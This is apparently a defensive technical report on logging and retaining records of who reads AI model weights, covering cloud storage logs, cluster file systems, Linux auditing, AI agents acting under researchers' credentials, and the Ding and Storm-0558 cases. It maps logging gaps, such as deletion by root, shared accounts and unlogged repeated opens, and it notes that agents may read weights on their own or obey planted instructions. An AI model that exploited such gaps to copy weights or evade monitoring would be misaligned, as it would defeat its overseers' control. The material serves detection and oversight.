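In November 2025, AWS introduced summaries that group data events into five-minute blocks, for an extra $0.03 per 100,000 events analysed (AWS, 2025). An hour-long read would span about twelve blocks. AWS says one version lists who used each resource, how often and for which actions. AWS mentions counts, error rates and actions in describing the summaries, but not bytes, so a reviewer would probably still need the individual records to establish how much data somebody took.

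Grouping matters most when many machines read the same checkpoint. If 1,000 inference servers load the model under one service identity, the daily total for that identity is 2,000 TB, and one more full read raises it by 0.1%. In the grouped records, the extra read is a separate entry with its own source address, which alert rules can compare with the list of known servers. This works only if each server fetches its own copy. If one server fetches the model and passes it to the other 999, object storage records a single read, and any record of the transfers between servers has to come from the cluster.

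### Encryption keys provide a second record

Cloud providers encrypt stored files, and the use of the keys can produce a separate log. A storage service typically encrypts a file with a data key and stores that key beside the file, encrypted under a master key that can be held in a separate key service. When somebody reads the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service for decryption, and the key service can record the time, the identity and the master key involved. The reader receives the file already decrypted, so the encryption does not stop an insider who has permission to use the key.

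The customer gets this log only by choosing a key in the key service. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted all new uploads by default with keys it manages itself. Reads of files encrypted this way leave no key-use record for the customer.

If the checkpoint is encrypted with a key in Amazon's key service, each of the 238,419 requests in the example would use the key separately unless caching is on. CloudTrail treats these uses as management events, so the first copy of the records is free. Each further copy costs $2.00 per 100,000 events, or $4.77 for the whole read. Because the volume is so high, Amazon lets customers exclude key-service events from a trail, so a defender should check that the trail covering the weights includes them.

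Caching keys removes much of the detail from these records. S3's Bucket Keys feature reduces cost by reusing a temporary key for the whole bucket, so the key service receives far fewer requests and its records identify the bucket instead of the object. A full read that would have left 238,419 key-use records might leave only a few. A developer can recover some of the detail by giving each important model its own master key, because each record then identifies the model, even if it covers thousands of reads.

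On Google Cloud, the log of key use is a Data Access log, so an administrator has to enable it separately. On Azure, a customer's key normally protects the storage account's encryption key rather than each file, so records of its use show little about individual reads.

Key-use records also contain no byte count, and a single use may precede the delivery of 8 MiB or of an entire file. Their main value is their independence from the storage log. A different team can own the keys in a separate account that also receives the key-use records, so the storage log's administrator may be unable to alter them. If these records show a researcher's account decrypting a model's key on a night when the storage log shows no reads, the storage log is incomplete.

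### Copies, replication, snapshots and signed links

Data can also leave a bucket without an ordinary download. In a server-side copy, a user asks the storage service to copy an object to another bucket, and the data never passes through the user's machine. S3 has separate operation names for copying, and AWS's sample query for investigating a user selects only downloads, uploads and deletions, so a reviewer who reuses it has to add copies. The service sends the user only a short confirmation, so a total of delivered bytes could show almost nothing for a 2 TB copy. The size of the copied object is a better measure of how much data was copied.

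Google writes two log entries for each copy, one for the read and one for the write. If the copy uses rewrite, Google's method for copying large objects, the read entry includes the destination bucket. On S3, CloudTrail sends records of a request to both the account that made it and the account that owns the bucket. A developer that has turned on data events therefore has a record if an outside account reads its files.

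Replication is a standing rule that automatically copies new objects to another bucket. A person creates the rule, and a service identity does the copying. The default logs record the rule's creation because it is an administrative action. CloudTrail can also record the start of replication for individual objects as InitiateReplication events. A defender should compare the destination of every new or changed rule with a list of approved backup locations, because a single change can send every checkpoint saved from then on to an unapproved bucket.

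If a checkpoint is on a virtual disk attached to a machine, someone can copy it by taking a snapshot of the disk. A snapshot copies the whole disk below the level of files, so no record mentions the checkpoint. The default administrative log records who created the snapshot and whether anyone shared it with another account. Amazon also lets programs read a snapshot's contents directly, but CloudTrail records those reads only if the customer enables an additional type of data event. To tell which snapshot records involve weights, the developer needs an up-to-date list of the disks that hold them.

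A signed link is a web address that lets anyone who has it download a file without logging in, until the link expires. S3's records show the identity that signed the link and the network address of whoever used it, and the signer and user may be different people. Both S3 logs mark these requests with the value QueryString in the authentication field. Azure records a hash of the link's token, so an investigator can find every download made with the same link. On Google Cloud, a developer's own tool for issuing links can include a ticket number, which appears in the audit record of each download. The signature covers this number, so the recipient cannot change it. A program can create a signed link without contacting the storage service, so a defender should expect a record of the link's use but not necessarily of its creation.

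| Operation | Records to look for | Settings to check |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side copy | Copy operations, measured by object size | S3: the trail's filters include copies. Google: DATA_READ and DATA_WRITE are on. Azure: StorageRead and StorageWrite are on. |
| Replication | A new or changed rule, then each object copied | The developer keeps administrative logs, and the trail covers the source bucket |
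| Snapshot | Creation, sharing and direct reading | The developer keeps administrative logs; on Amazon, data events for snapshots are on |
| Signed link | Requests that authenticate through the link | Read logging is on, and links to weights expire quickly or don't work at all |

A developer can test these settings by making a dummy checkpoint of random numbers, then downloading it, copying it to another bucket, replicating it, taking a snapshot of a disk that holds it, and opening it through a signed link. The developer then checks which records appear and how long each takes to arrive, since Google's and Microsoft's pages on these logs don't give delivery times. The test is worth repeating whenever the developer adds a bucket or changes a trail.

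## What can be recorded once the weights are on a compute cluster?

The bucket's log covers only requests to the bucket. On many clusters, a program fetches a checkpoint once, under a service identity, and saves it where other machines can read it quickly. Suppose a loading service copies a checkpoint to a cluster on Monday, and 40 people run 300 jobs on that copy during the week. The bucket's log shows only one full read, by the loading service. An investigator who suspects one of the 40 people needs records from the cluster itself.

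On the cluster, the weights usually pass from a shared file system to a machine's local disk, and then into its GPU memory.

| Where the weights are | What the developer can log | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Each request, with its identity and usually its bytes | The people and jobs that later use the copy |
| Shared file system | Who opened each file and from which machine; on some systems, bytes read by each job | Bytes read from each file, and some repeated opens |
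| Local disk | Which process opened each file, and under which login | Bytes, and often the job or container |
| GPU memory | Which job held the GPUs, attempts to attach to its memory, and files it saved | Which weights a program copied out of memory |

### The shared file system

Clusters often keep active checkpoints on a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read them at once. In Lustre, an open-source system common in supercomputing, a machine sends a request to a metadata server to open a file, then fetches the contents from the storage servers. The metadata server is a convenient central place to record who opened which file, but the file's contents don't pass through it.

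Lustre keeps these records in a changelog. According to Lustre's manual, the changelog omits file opens and refused attempts to open files unless an administrator enables them. An open record contains the time, the file's internal number, the numeric IDs of the user and group, the client machine's network address, and whether the user asked to read or write. An investigator has to translate the file number into a path and the user ID into a name.

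These records are much smaller than the bucket's. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) describes a test of the feature at the storage company DataDirect Networks, in which reading 10,000 files added 20,000 records, presumably an open and a close for each file. Buisson advises allowing 125 bytes per record. Loading the 500-file checkpoint would therefore add about 1,000 records and 125 KB, compared with 238,419 records and about 260 MB for the same load from a bucket.

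Once a user has opened a file for reading, Lustre doesn't record further opens for reading by the same user until that user closes it. The manual explains that a parallel job may open the same file thousands of times. But if 300 jobs run under one service account, and one of them keeps a weight file open all week, there may be no record that the other 299 opened it. A developer can avoid this by running each job under the user ID of the person who submitted it.

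Administrators can also exclude machines from the changelog. The manual suggests this for backup machines, which would otherwise add a huge number of entries. This seems unwise for weights, because reading them for a backup looks much like stealing them.

To find out how much data a job read, the developer needs a separate Lustre feature called jobstats, which is also off by default. The storage servers keep a running total of bytes read for each job number. These totals don't identify the files, but an investigator can combine them with the open records. If job 88213 opened all 500 files and read 2.0 TB, it probably read the whole checkpoint. The job number comes from a setting inside the user's own process, so it could be false, and an investigator has to check it against the scheduler's records.

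Other file systems have similar features with different gaps. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* states that IBM Storage Scale captures all accesses to a monitored file system, even those made directly on a machine by root, the Linux administrator account with almost unrestricted access. IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* lists the process ID as a recorded field, which helps connect an open event to a job. But an open event doesn't always mean that someone read the file's contents. According to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, a command that only displays a file's attributes can also cause one.

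WEKA, a commercial file system, has auditing off by default. According to WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, the "read" category covers only listing a directory, while opening a file falls under "open". An administrator who enabled only "read" would therefore have no record of anyone opening a checkpoint. Like Lustre, WEKA does not log some repeated opens.

The file system's servers also do not record reads that a machine serves from its own memory cache, as on Lablup's cluster. *The Lustre Storage Architecture* (2019) calls for auditing on client machines as well as servers, since only the client can record access to cached data in reasonable detail.

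### Local disks and GPU memory

Jobs often copy a checkpoint to a fast disk inside the machine, and later reads from that disk never reach the shared file system. If an administrator sets a rule for a directory on that disk, the Linux kernel's audit system records when a program opens a file there. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that sets these rules, the rules don't cover individual reads because those would overwhelm the logs. That is reasonable, since Lablup's figures imply about three million reads for a single checkpoint load. As a result, the log shows that a program opened a file but not how many bytes it read.

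The audit system's most useful field for attribution is the login ID. Red Hat's *Audit System Reference* defines it as an ID that a user receives at login and that every later process inherits, even if the user switches to another account. In a reply on the Linux audit mailing list, Steve (2013) explains that if an employee named Joe logs in and then switches to a shared account called "british", the login ID is still that of the account he logged in with. He adds that every login receives a session number, so an investigator can tell apart two simultaneous logins to the same account.

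The login ID works less well for jobs. Schedulers and container software usually run as daemons, background programs that serve many users. In a linux-audit mailing list exchange (2017), a user who had started a shared daemon from his own account complained that files read through it always appeared under his login ID, even when a colleague had requested them. The reply advised letting the system start the daemon, but a daemon started that way has no login ID, and the log shows 4294967295 in its place (*audit.rules(7)*). A reviewer who sees that number next to a weight file can tell that a background program opened the file, but not which user requested it.

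Containers, which are packages that each run a program separately from others on the same machine, add another difficulty. The standard Linux audit tool predates containers and records nothing about them, according to *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026). Of the tools the study compared, only Tracee and Tetragon record events from the software that manages containers across a cluster. Both use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel.

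Houssel and colleagues also recommend recording at the points where the kernel checks permissions. Tools that record a file's name when a request first arrives can log a different name from that of the file the kernel opens. By the time of the permission check, the kernel has its own copy of the request, so a mismatch is much less likely.

Once a program has copied the weights into GPU memory, it can use them without reading the files again. The developer can still record which job held the GPUs, as well as attempts by one process to inspect another's memory, as debugging tools do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend detecting attempts at unauthorised memory inspection and auditing privileged access to model files on each machine.

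A job that has loaded a model can also save it as a new checkpoint, as fine-tuning jobs routinely do. A log of reads doesn't connect the new file to the original. The developer therefore also needs to record the large files that jobs write, along with the job number, and log reads of those files.

### Jobs, containers and network traffic

The records described so far mostly contain numbers for users, processes and machines. A scheduler's accounting records connect those numbers to work that somebody requested. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, can store each job's number, user, start and end times, and machines in a database if an administrator has set one up. The entry doesn't list the files the job read. It also gives little detail about interactive jobs, in which a researcher reserves a machine and types commands for several hours, because all those commands belong to one job.

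Many clusters use Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers, instead of or alongside such a scheduler. Its audit log records requests to its control server once an administrator has supplied a policy. The log can show that somebody started a container with the weights attached, or opened a command line inside a running one, but not which files the person then read. At the "Metadata" level, the log shows who created a container, but only the "Request" level and above include the request's contents, such as which storage the container could reach.

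When a researcher submits a job to Kubernetes, a Kubernetes program normally creates the containers for it, so the record of each container's creation shows that program's identity. The researcher's name is in the earlier record of the job's creation, and an investigator has to follow the link from the container back to the job to find it.

Network flow records can help trace transfers of the weights from one machine to another. A flow record typically contains two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes, but no file names or users. To reduce the work, many networks examine only a sample of packets, the small units in which data travels. Sampling loses little information about transfers as large as a model. At 1,500 bytes per packet, a 2 TB transfer takes about 1.3 billion packets, so a sample of one in a thousand would include about 1.3 million.

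Large clusters also have network cards that write directly into another machine's memory without involving the operating system. Software that logs network flows on the machine may miss this traffic, so the developer should check that the switches count it. Even a complete count is hard to interpret within a training cluster, where GPUs normally exchange terabytes.

### Overhead and lost records

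Most published measurements of overhead come from tests that strain the audit system much more than loading a checkpoint does. Houssel and colleagues had a program write 50,000 files of 512 KB each while eBPF programs recorded every new file. Recording added roughly 7 to 13% to the CPU time, depending on the method. Per gigabyte, that workload involves nearly 8,000 times as many files as a checkpoint stored in 4 GB pieces. Recording weight reads therefore probably adds far less overhead, though none of these studies measured it.

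*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) supports that expectation. Its audit system, NoDrop, added an average overhead of 6.58% compared with Linux without auditing, but programs that mainly calculate generated almost no events to record. GPU jobs also spend most of their time calculating.

Loss of records is the more serious problem. Houssel and colleagues tested SPADE, a research system built on the standard Linux audit tool, and found that it lost 91 to 99% of the events they counted. An eBPF system called eAudit lost none in the same tests, and added 5.9% to CPU time for network work and 12% for file work. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports a different set of seven stress tests. QuickLog2, which also extends the standard tool, lost at least 90% of its records in six of them. eAudit lost up to 4.9%, and Nitro, the paper's own system,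 lost up to 2.2%.

The tests deliberately produced far more events than a few rules for weight directories would, so these results don't mean that a cluster with standard Linux auditing loses nine out of ten weight reads. But a busy machine may reach its limit if an administrator turns on many other rules, and the lost records could include the opening of a checkpoint. Narrow rules help. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and needed records from only one. In a test that repeatedly started programs, selecting that container before the recording program ran added 0.45% overhead, while recording both and discarding the unwanted events afterwards added 1.66%.

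The developer can also monitor for lost audit records. The Linux audit system counts them, but Ubuntu's manual describes how to reset the count, so a collector should save it before a reset. WEKA sends a LOST_AUDIT message with the estimated start and end of a gap in the records. If a gap covers the time of a suspected theft, the lack of a read record for that time doesn't show that nobody read the weights.

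Writing to a central log can also become a bottleneck, as it did for the changelog in Buisson's test with just 32 client machines. For work that opens and creates many files, he suggested keeping the changelog on a separate storage device or in memory. A changelog held only in memory would be lost if the server failed, so a separate device seems better for an audit trail.

### Joining the records

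In this invented example, an evaluation job reads checkpoint X directly from the bucket. All the records below are complete, and each shares a detail with the next.

| Record | Contents | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Storage request | 14:05 to 14:19; checkpoint X; 500 files; 2.0 TB; service identity cluster-reader; session job-88213; machine gpu-217 | Service identity and session name |
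| Credential log | 14:03; a cluster-reader credential for job 88213; valid for checkpoint X until 15:03 | Job number |
| Scheduler | Job 88213; user mlee; machine gpu-217; 14:03 to 16:41 | User |
| Approval | Ticket WR-412; mlee may evaluate checkpoint X from 10 to 24 September; signed by the team's manager | None needed |

The investigator starts with a service identity that thousands of jobs use and narrows the search to one researcher with permission to read this checkpoint on that date. The scheduler and storage records also show the same machine and times, which makes a false match unlikely.

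If the storage record lacks the session name, the investigator can only look for jobs that were running on gpu-217 at 14:05. If the machine was running three jobs for three people, there are three suspects. If the storage log shows only the address of a gateway shared by 1,000 machines, there may be hundreds of suspects. Byte totals for each job could narrow the list, but only if the developer had been collecting them. Matching by time also requires the machines' clocks to agree, because a clock that is three minutes wrong could make the read appear to have begun before the job did.

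Other missing fields break the chain further along:

| Missing field | What the investigator is left with |
|---|---|
| Job name in the storage record | Every job that could have used the service identity at that time |
| Person in the scheduler's record | Everyone who can submit jobs through the team's shared account |
| Checkpoint in the approval | Permission to evaluate some model, but perhaps not this one |
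| Dates in the approval | Permission that may have ended before the read |

Short-lived credentials for each job supply the missing job name. When the scheduler starts job 88213, a separate identity service issues a credential that names the job, allows it to read only checkpoint X, and expires after an hour unless renewed. The storage service then records the job's name with every request. The researcher's program can't change that name, whereas it could change a label it attached to its own requests. Someone who copied the credential could use it until it expired, but the requests would probably come from a machine where job 88213 wasn't running.

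These credentials do not help once the job reads a copy on the shared file system, which usually identifies readers by user ID. The investigator then starts from the record of the file being opened, which contains Lee's user ID and the address of gpu-217, and uses the scheduler's record to identify the job. If the cluster runs every job under one shared user ID, the investigator again has to match records by machine and time.

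If a team shares an account, the scheduler records only that "eval-team" submitted the job, and no storage setting can recover which member it was. The developer has to require people to submit jobs under their own names, or have the team's submission tool record who requested each one. Even then, a complete chain of records shows only that Lee's account submitted the job. As with Linwei Ding's badge at Google, showing that Lee was using the account takes separate evidence, such as a login with a hardware key from a known laptop.

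### Administrators and records on the same machine

Anyone with root access to a machine can usually alter or delete the records stored there. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, which covers the company's Data Fabric storage software, states that root and one other account can read, copy and delete the audit logs. Root can also stop the logging program or change its rules. This matters on research clusters because developers may give researchers root access so they can install drivers or debug a training job.

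Root access can also prevent a genuine record from identifying who read a file. HPE's *Example Log Entries for Audited File System Operations* shows a read recorded with user ID 0 (root) and a network address. If ten administrators can act as root on that machine, any of them could have read the file. Steve advises against direct root logins for this reason. If people log in under their own names first, the Linux login ID still identifies them after they switch to root. Ubuntu's manual describes a setting that prevents later changes to the login ID but warns that the setting can cause problems in some containers.

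Cryptographic protection of local logs is limited against insiders who have root access. Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who gains root access during the attack. Their method lets an auditor detect changes to records written before that moment, but it can't guarantee records that the attacker creates afterwards. An administrator who already has root access can create such records from the start.

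The developer should therefore send each record to another machine as soon as the system creates it. If a machine forwards its log once an hour, an administrator could delete up to an hour of records before anyone else has a copy. Forwarding every second reduces that to about a second of records. The cluster's administrators should not control the machine that collects the records. Protecting the records from alteration on that machine is a separate problem.

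Forwarding records promptly doesn't ensure that a machine keeps sending them. The collector needs to detect when a machine stops, which it can do if every machine sends a regular signal, such as WEKA's HEARTBEAT messages. A running GPU server that sends no signals for ten minutes is worth investigating, even if the cause is usually a fault. The file system servers' records provide another check, since root access to a compute machine doesn't give an administrator control over those servers. If Lustre recorded 500 opens from gpu-217 and the machine's own log contains none, the local log is incomplete or its rules don't cover the directory.

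### AI agents under a researcher's account

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or submitting jobs. Many agents run under the credentials of the researcher who started them. The operating system then gives the agent's processes the researcher's user ID and login ID, so a record of the agent opening a checkpoint looks the same as a record of the researcher opening it.

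It is no longer rare for AI agents to act under an employee's user ID. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform. If 1,000 employees had started them, each would have had 30 on average. An access log that showed only the employee's name could not distinguish the employee from those 30 agents. On Lustre, the log might also omit some reads, since 30 agents with the same user ID can leave a single record when they open the same file.

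If a central platform starts the agents and runs as a daemon, the agents may have no login ID, or they may have that of the engineer who last restarted the platform. That engineer could then appear to have read every checkpoint that anyone's agent opened.

To separate the person from the agent, a record needs a field for each. The table compares two invented reads of checkpoint X.

| Field | Lee reads it | An agent reads it for Lee |
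|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | mlee | mlee |
| Actor | mlee, login session 4471 | agent-20931 |
| Started by | Lee's login with a hardware key | agent-20877, which Lee started |
| Model behind the actor | None | Name and version |
| Task | Ticket WR-412 | Ticket WR-412 and the text of the instructions |
| Action | Command and time | Command, time and the agent's preceding steps |
| Approval of this action | Ticket WR-412 | Ticket WR-412, and who or what allowed the command |

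A log has to record the responsible person and the actor separately, because Lee may be accountable for the agent without having asked it to read the checkpoint. The agent may have followed her instructions, chosen to read the file on its own, or obeyed text that somebody else had planted in a document it opened. An investigator can distinguish these explanations only with a record of the instructions and the agent's earlier steps. To detect planted instructions, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the prompts and the sources of documents that an application retrieves, and the same records would help here.

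When one agent starts another, the record also has to preserve the chain back to a person. In the example, Lee started agent-20877, which started agent-20931. If the platform recorded only the immediate parent and deleted its records of finished agents, nobody could connect the read to Lee a month later.

Developers appear to monitor their agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public material from Anthropic, OpenAI and others to model a typical developer. The modelled developer has extensive logging, automated flagging, and people who examine a minority of cases in depth, though the paper notes that some developers may not do all of this. It also questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. The read in the example took 14 minutes, so a review after 30 minutes could help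 explain it but could not interrupt it.

The best remedy is probably to give every agent its own identity and a short-lived credential, with fewer permissions than the researcher. An agent that fixes plotting code doesn't need to read weights just because Lee can. With separate identities, the storage log would show agent-20931 as the reader, and the platform's records would show that it was working for Lee. Anyone who obtained the credential could still act as the agent, so the platform should deliver it directly to the agent's container and raise an alert if it is used from another machine.

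## How long should the records be kept, and how can they be protected from alteration?

An audit trail that identifies the person and job behind each read is useful only if it still exists when somebody suspects a theft. A developer has to decide how long to keep each record (the retention period) without knowing which reads will matter.

### Retention and the delay before discovery

A record of a read survives until an investigator looks for it if

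retention period ≥ date of the search − date of the read

When a theft takes place in many steps, records have to be kept long enough to cover the first one. In the Ding case, the main series of uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, and Google found it on about 29 December 2023. Logs would have had to be kept for about 19 months to cover the whole series.

| Retention | Oldest record left on 29 December 2023 | Part of the 346-day series still on record |
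|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 September 2023 | None |
| 6 months | 29 June 2023 | None |
| 12 months | 29 December 2022 | The last 124 days |
| 30 months | 29 June 2021 | All of it |

With 90 days of records, Google would have had logs of only the December upload, which had already set off an alert. With 12 months, it could have proved that Ding took files but not how much he took, because it would have lost the records of the first 222 days. If the files had been checkpoints, the developer would not have known which models had been taken.

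Records also keep expiring while people decide what to do. Google questioned Ding by 8 December and searched his history three weeks later. A 12-month retention rule would have deleted another 21 days of the earliest records during that wait. A developer should therefore suspend deletion of a person's records as soon as an investigator opens a case, without waiting for anyone to confirm the suspicion.

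A developer's own experience is a poor guide to how long it should keep records. If it keeps them for 90 days, every theft it finds in them will be less than 90 days old, and 90 days will look sufficient. Jackson's *IT log and Record Retention* gives the example of a healthcare organisation that discovers an attack four months after it began but has only the 90 days of activity kept in CloudTrail's Event history. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Secure Log Storage* (2024) describes six months as a common period and says longer is generally better for investigators.

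### The periods in existing rules

The 30-month figure comes from M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum to US federal agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget. According to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, the memorandum required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded it on 22 May 2026 and set a lower minimum, requiring agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

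Vought, who directs the office, wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* adds that storage costs had risen sharply and that most agencies never reached the highest level of the old scheme. These are reasons not to keep every log from every system for 30 months, but they have little bearing on a narrow set of records on a company's most valuable files.

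Agencies may still have to keep cybersecurity event logs for the longer period. PUPUWEB's *US National Archives Records Administration updates record retention rules* says that the National Archives' schedule requires agencies to keep these logs for 30 months. The new memorandum leaves other records schedules in effect, so agencies must follow this one too if it is still in force.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. WithPCI's *Retain audit log history for at least 12 months* reproduces the rule, which is Requirement 10.5.1 of version 4.0.1. It appears to still be in force, since AWS's *Centralize and protect logs against tampering* gives customers the same periods.

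| Rule | Quickly searchable | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 | 12 months | 30 months | Rescinded May 2026 |
| M-26-14 | 6 months | 12 months | In force for most US civilian agencies |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | 3 months | 12 months | Apparently in force for card data |

Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, points out that an agency can reach the "Advanced" level in the memorandum's scoring scheme with only three months of searchable logs and still break the six-month minimum.

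None of these rules specifically covers model weights, and a developer that followed the current versions would have lost most of the records in a case like Ding's. Two of them set a period of 12 months, probably as a compromise over cost across thousands of systems.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

When intruders breached Microsoft in 2023, some victims had the right log, others didn't, and Microsoft's own records had expired. The intruders came from outside, but the problems with the logs would be the same in an insider case. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts.

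Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that several sources link to the Chinese government. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and could use it to make tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group open company and government mailboxes too. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

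The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening each mailbox with those that normally did. On 15 June 2023 the team noticed anomalies, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. Although the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before, the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June.

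The department had the log because it paid for G5, a government subscription with enhanced logging. Few if any other victims did. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but it could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first reported that the group had taken Commerce's data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. British victims also lacked the enhanced logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

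Buying the log helped only if someone analysed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, because of its volume. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated the intruders' method, it concluded that they could not have read the mail without generating these records.

Short log retention left the start date of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft had published 15 May as the start date, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the date rested on logs that Microsoft kept for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's report is 17 May. When the first sign of an intruder falls near the start of the records, an investigator should suspect that the intrusion began earlier.

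Microsoft's log retention policies also kept it from establishing how the key was stolen. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), Microsoft proposed that a crashed system had left the key in a file, which the group reached through an engineer's account, but said that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs showing this. In March 2024 it corrected this explanation because it had not found any such file containing the key. Wiz, a cloud-security company, concluded in its *Storm-0558 Update* that Microsoft could account for only part of the group's activity, which might have stretched over two years.

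The group had access to the engineer's account between April and August 2021, and Microsoft realised in June 2023 that someone was misusing the key. If the theft happened during that period, which nobody has established, the delay was 22 to 26 months. In that case, 12 months of records would not have covered the theft, but 30 months would have, provided that the relevant systems had logged the access.

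In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised customers of its standard audit service detailed logs of email access, more than 30 other log types, and default retention of 180 days instead of 90, all at no extra cost. Retention rose in October, but Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quotes a security specialist who noted that MailItemsAccessed, the log that exposed the intrusion, would not follow until September 2024. A later Microsoft notice to administrators scheduled the log's general release for late June to mid-September 2024, about a year after the announcement.

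The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data without extra charge and keep the records for at least six months by default. It recommended that they keep access logs for a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and perhaps ten years or more for some valuable records.

The longer rule fits model weights better. Signing keys and checkpoints are both few in number, valuable for years and useful to a thief long after they are copied. If a developer uses a checkpoint for 18 months, the rule would require keeping the record of the first read for at least 42 months. Microsoft could make the stolen key useless by invalidating it, but nobody can invalidate a stolen model, which is a reason to keep records of weight reads even longer.

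### What longer retention costs

Hot storage holds records that reviewers and alert rules can search immediately. Cold storage is cheaper, but using its records takes an extra step, such as moving them from an archive into an analysis tool. Vought makes the same distinction between "searchable" and "retrievable" logs. Alert rules need hot records, but an investigator looking at a read from two years ago can usually wait a few hours for cold ones.

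Suppose a developer's jobs read a 2 TB checkpoint in full 190 times a day, as often as ByteDance's platform re-cut checkpoints. At 238,419 records per read and 1.1 KB per record, that produces about 45 million records, or 50 GB, a day. The table assumes that hot storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month and cold storage 0.1 cents, that the records are not compressed, and that the store already holds a full retention period of records.

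| Retention | Data held | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days hot | 4.5 TB | $1,200 |
| 6 months hot, 6 months cold | 18 TB | $2,600 |
| 12 months hot, 18 months cold | 46 TB | $5,400 |
| 30 months hot | 46 TB | $12,600 |

A fleet of 1,000 inference servers that each loaded the model once a day would add 262 GB a day and raise the third figure to about $33,000. Compression would reduce all of these figures. Even the uncompressed cost is negligible compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

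These figures exclude the software that indexes and searches the records, which can cost much more than the storage. A developer can limit that expense by indexing only the recent records and leaving the rest as compressed files. CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, which accompanies the new US memorandum, similarly advises agencies against using their security-analysis system as the central store for all logs, according to Barmettler. The guidance is for civilian agencies, but Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it too.

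Summaries can be kept longer than the raw records because they need little storage. The grouping described earlier turns 238,419 lines into one entry. At 1 KB per entry, 190 reads a day take up about 70 MB a year. Even with the 1,000 server loads included, ten years of summaries would fit in less than 5 GB.

Once the raw records are deleted and only a summary remains, nobody can check which byte ranges a program fetched, or separate two people's reads if the software combined them by mistake. A summary that leaves out reads below some size would also not show a theft carried out slowly in small pieces. The software should therefore add small reads to a running total for each person and checkpoint.

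Supporting records need to be kept as long as the storage records they explain. If a developer keeps storage records for 30 months but scheduler records for only six, a read from a year ago can be traced to "cluster-reader, job 88213" but not to the person who submitted the job. Missing user IDs, lists of the files in each checkpoint, approvals or records of finished AI agents can leave similar gaps. The simplest remedy is to join the records soon after the read and save the names in the summary while all the sources still exist.

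A reasonable schedule for weights would be to keep raw records for 12 months in hot storage and another 18 months in cold storage, and to keep summaries for the checkpoint's useful life plus at least two years. Privacy law may set an upper limit, because the logs also record what employees did. This schedule is a judgement based on very few cases. There is little evidence for keeping raw records for 30 months rather than, say, 36, but much stronger evidence against keeping them for only 90 days.

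Stored records can also become unusable even if nobody deletes them. Barmettler relays CISA's warning that events may arrive late, lose fields or end up in a storage tier that nobody can search. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reported this kind of fault in searches of Microsoft's audit log. Each quarter, a developer can check for such problems by picking a known read from 20 months earlier and timing how long a reviewer takes to find it.

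### Write-once storage and separate administrators

If records are kept for 30 months, someone could alter them at any point in that period. Write-once storage prevents this. A developer's collector writes each batch of records as a new file, the storage service attaches a date to it, and any request to overwrite or delete the file before that date fails. Amazon calls its version Object Lock.

In Object Lock's governance mode, people with a special permission can still remove the protection. In compliance mode, nobody can shorten the retention period, not even the account's most powerful user, but closing the account would still destroy the files. A defender should check which mode is on, when the lock expires, and who could close the account. Compliance mode also prevents people from correcting honest mistakes, so a developer should first try it with a retention period of a few days.

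According to Barmettler, CISA's architecture distinguishes searchable data, retrievable data, and designated "immutable evidentiary datasets". For model weights, both the read summaries and the raw records behind them belong in the last category, since a court or an insurer may want to see either.

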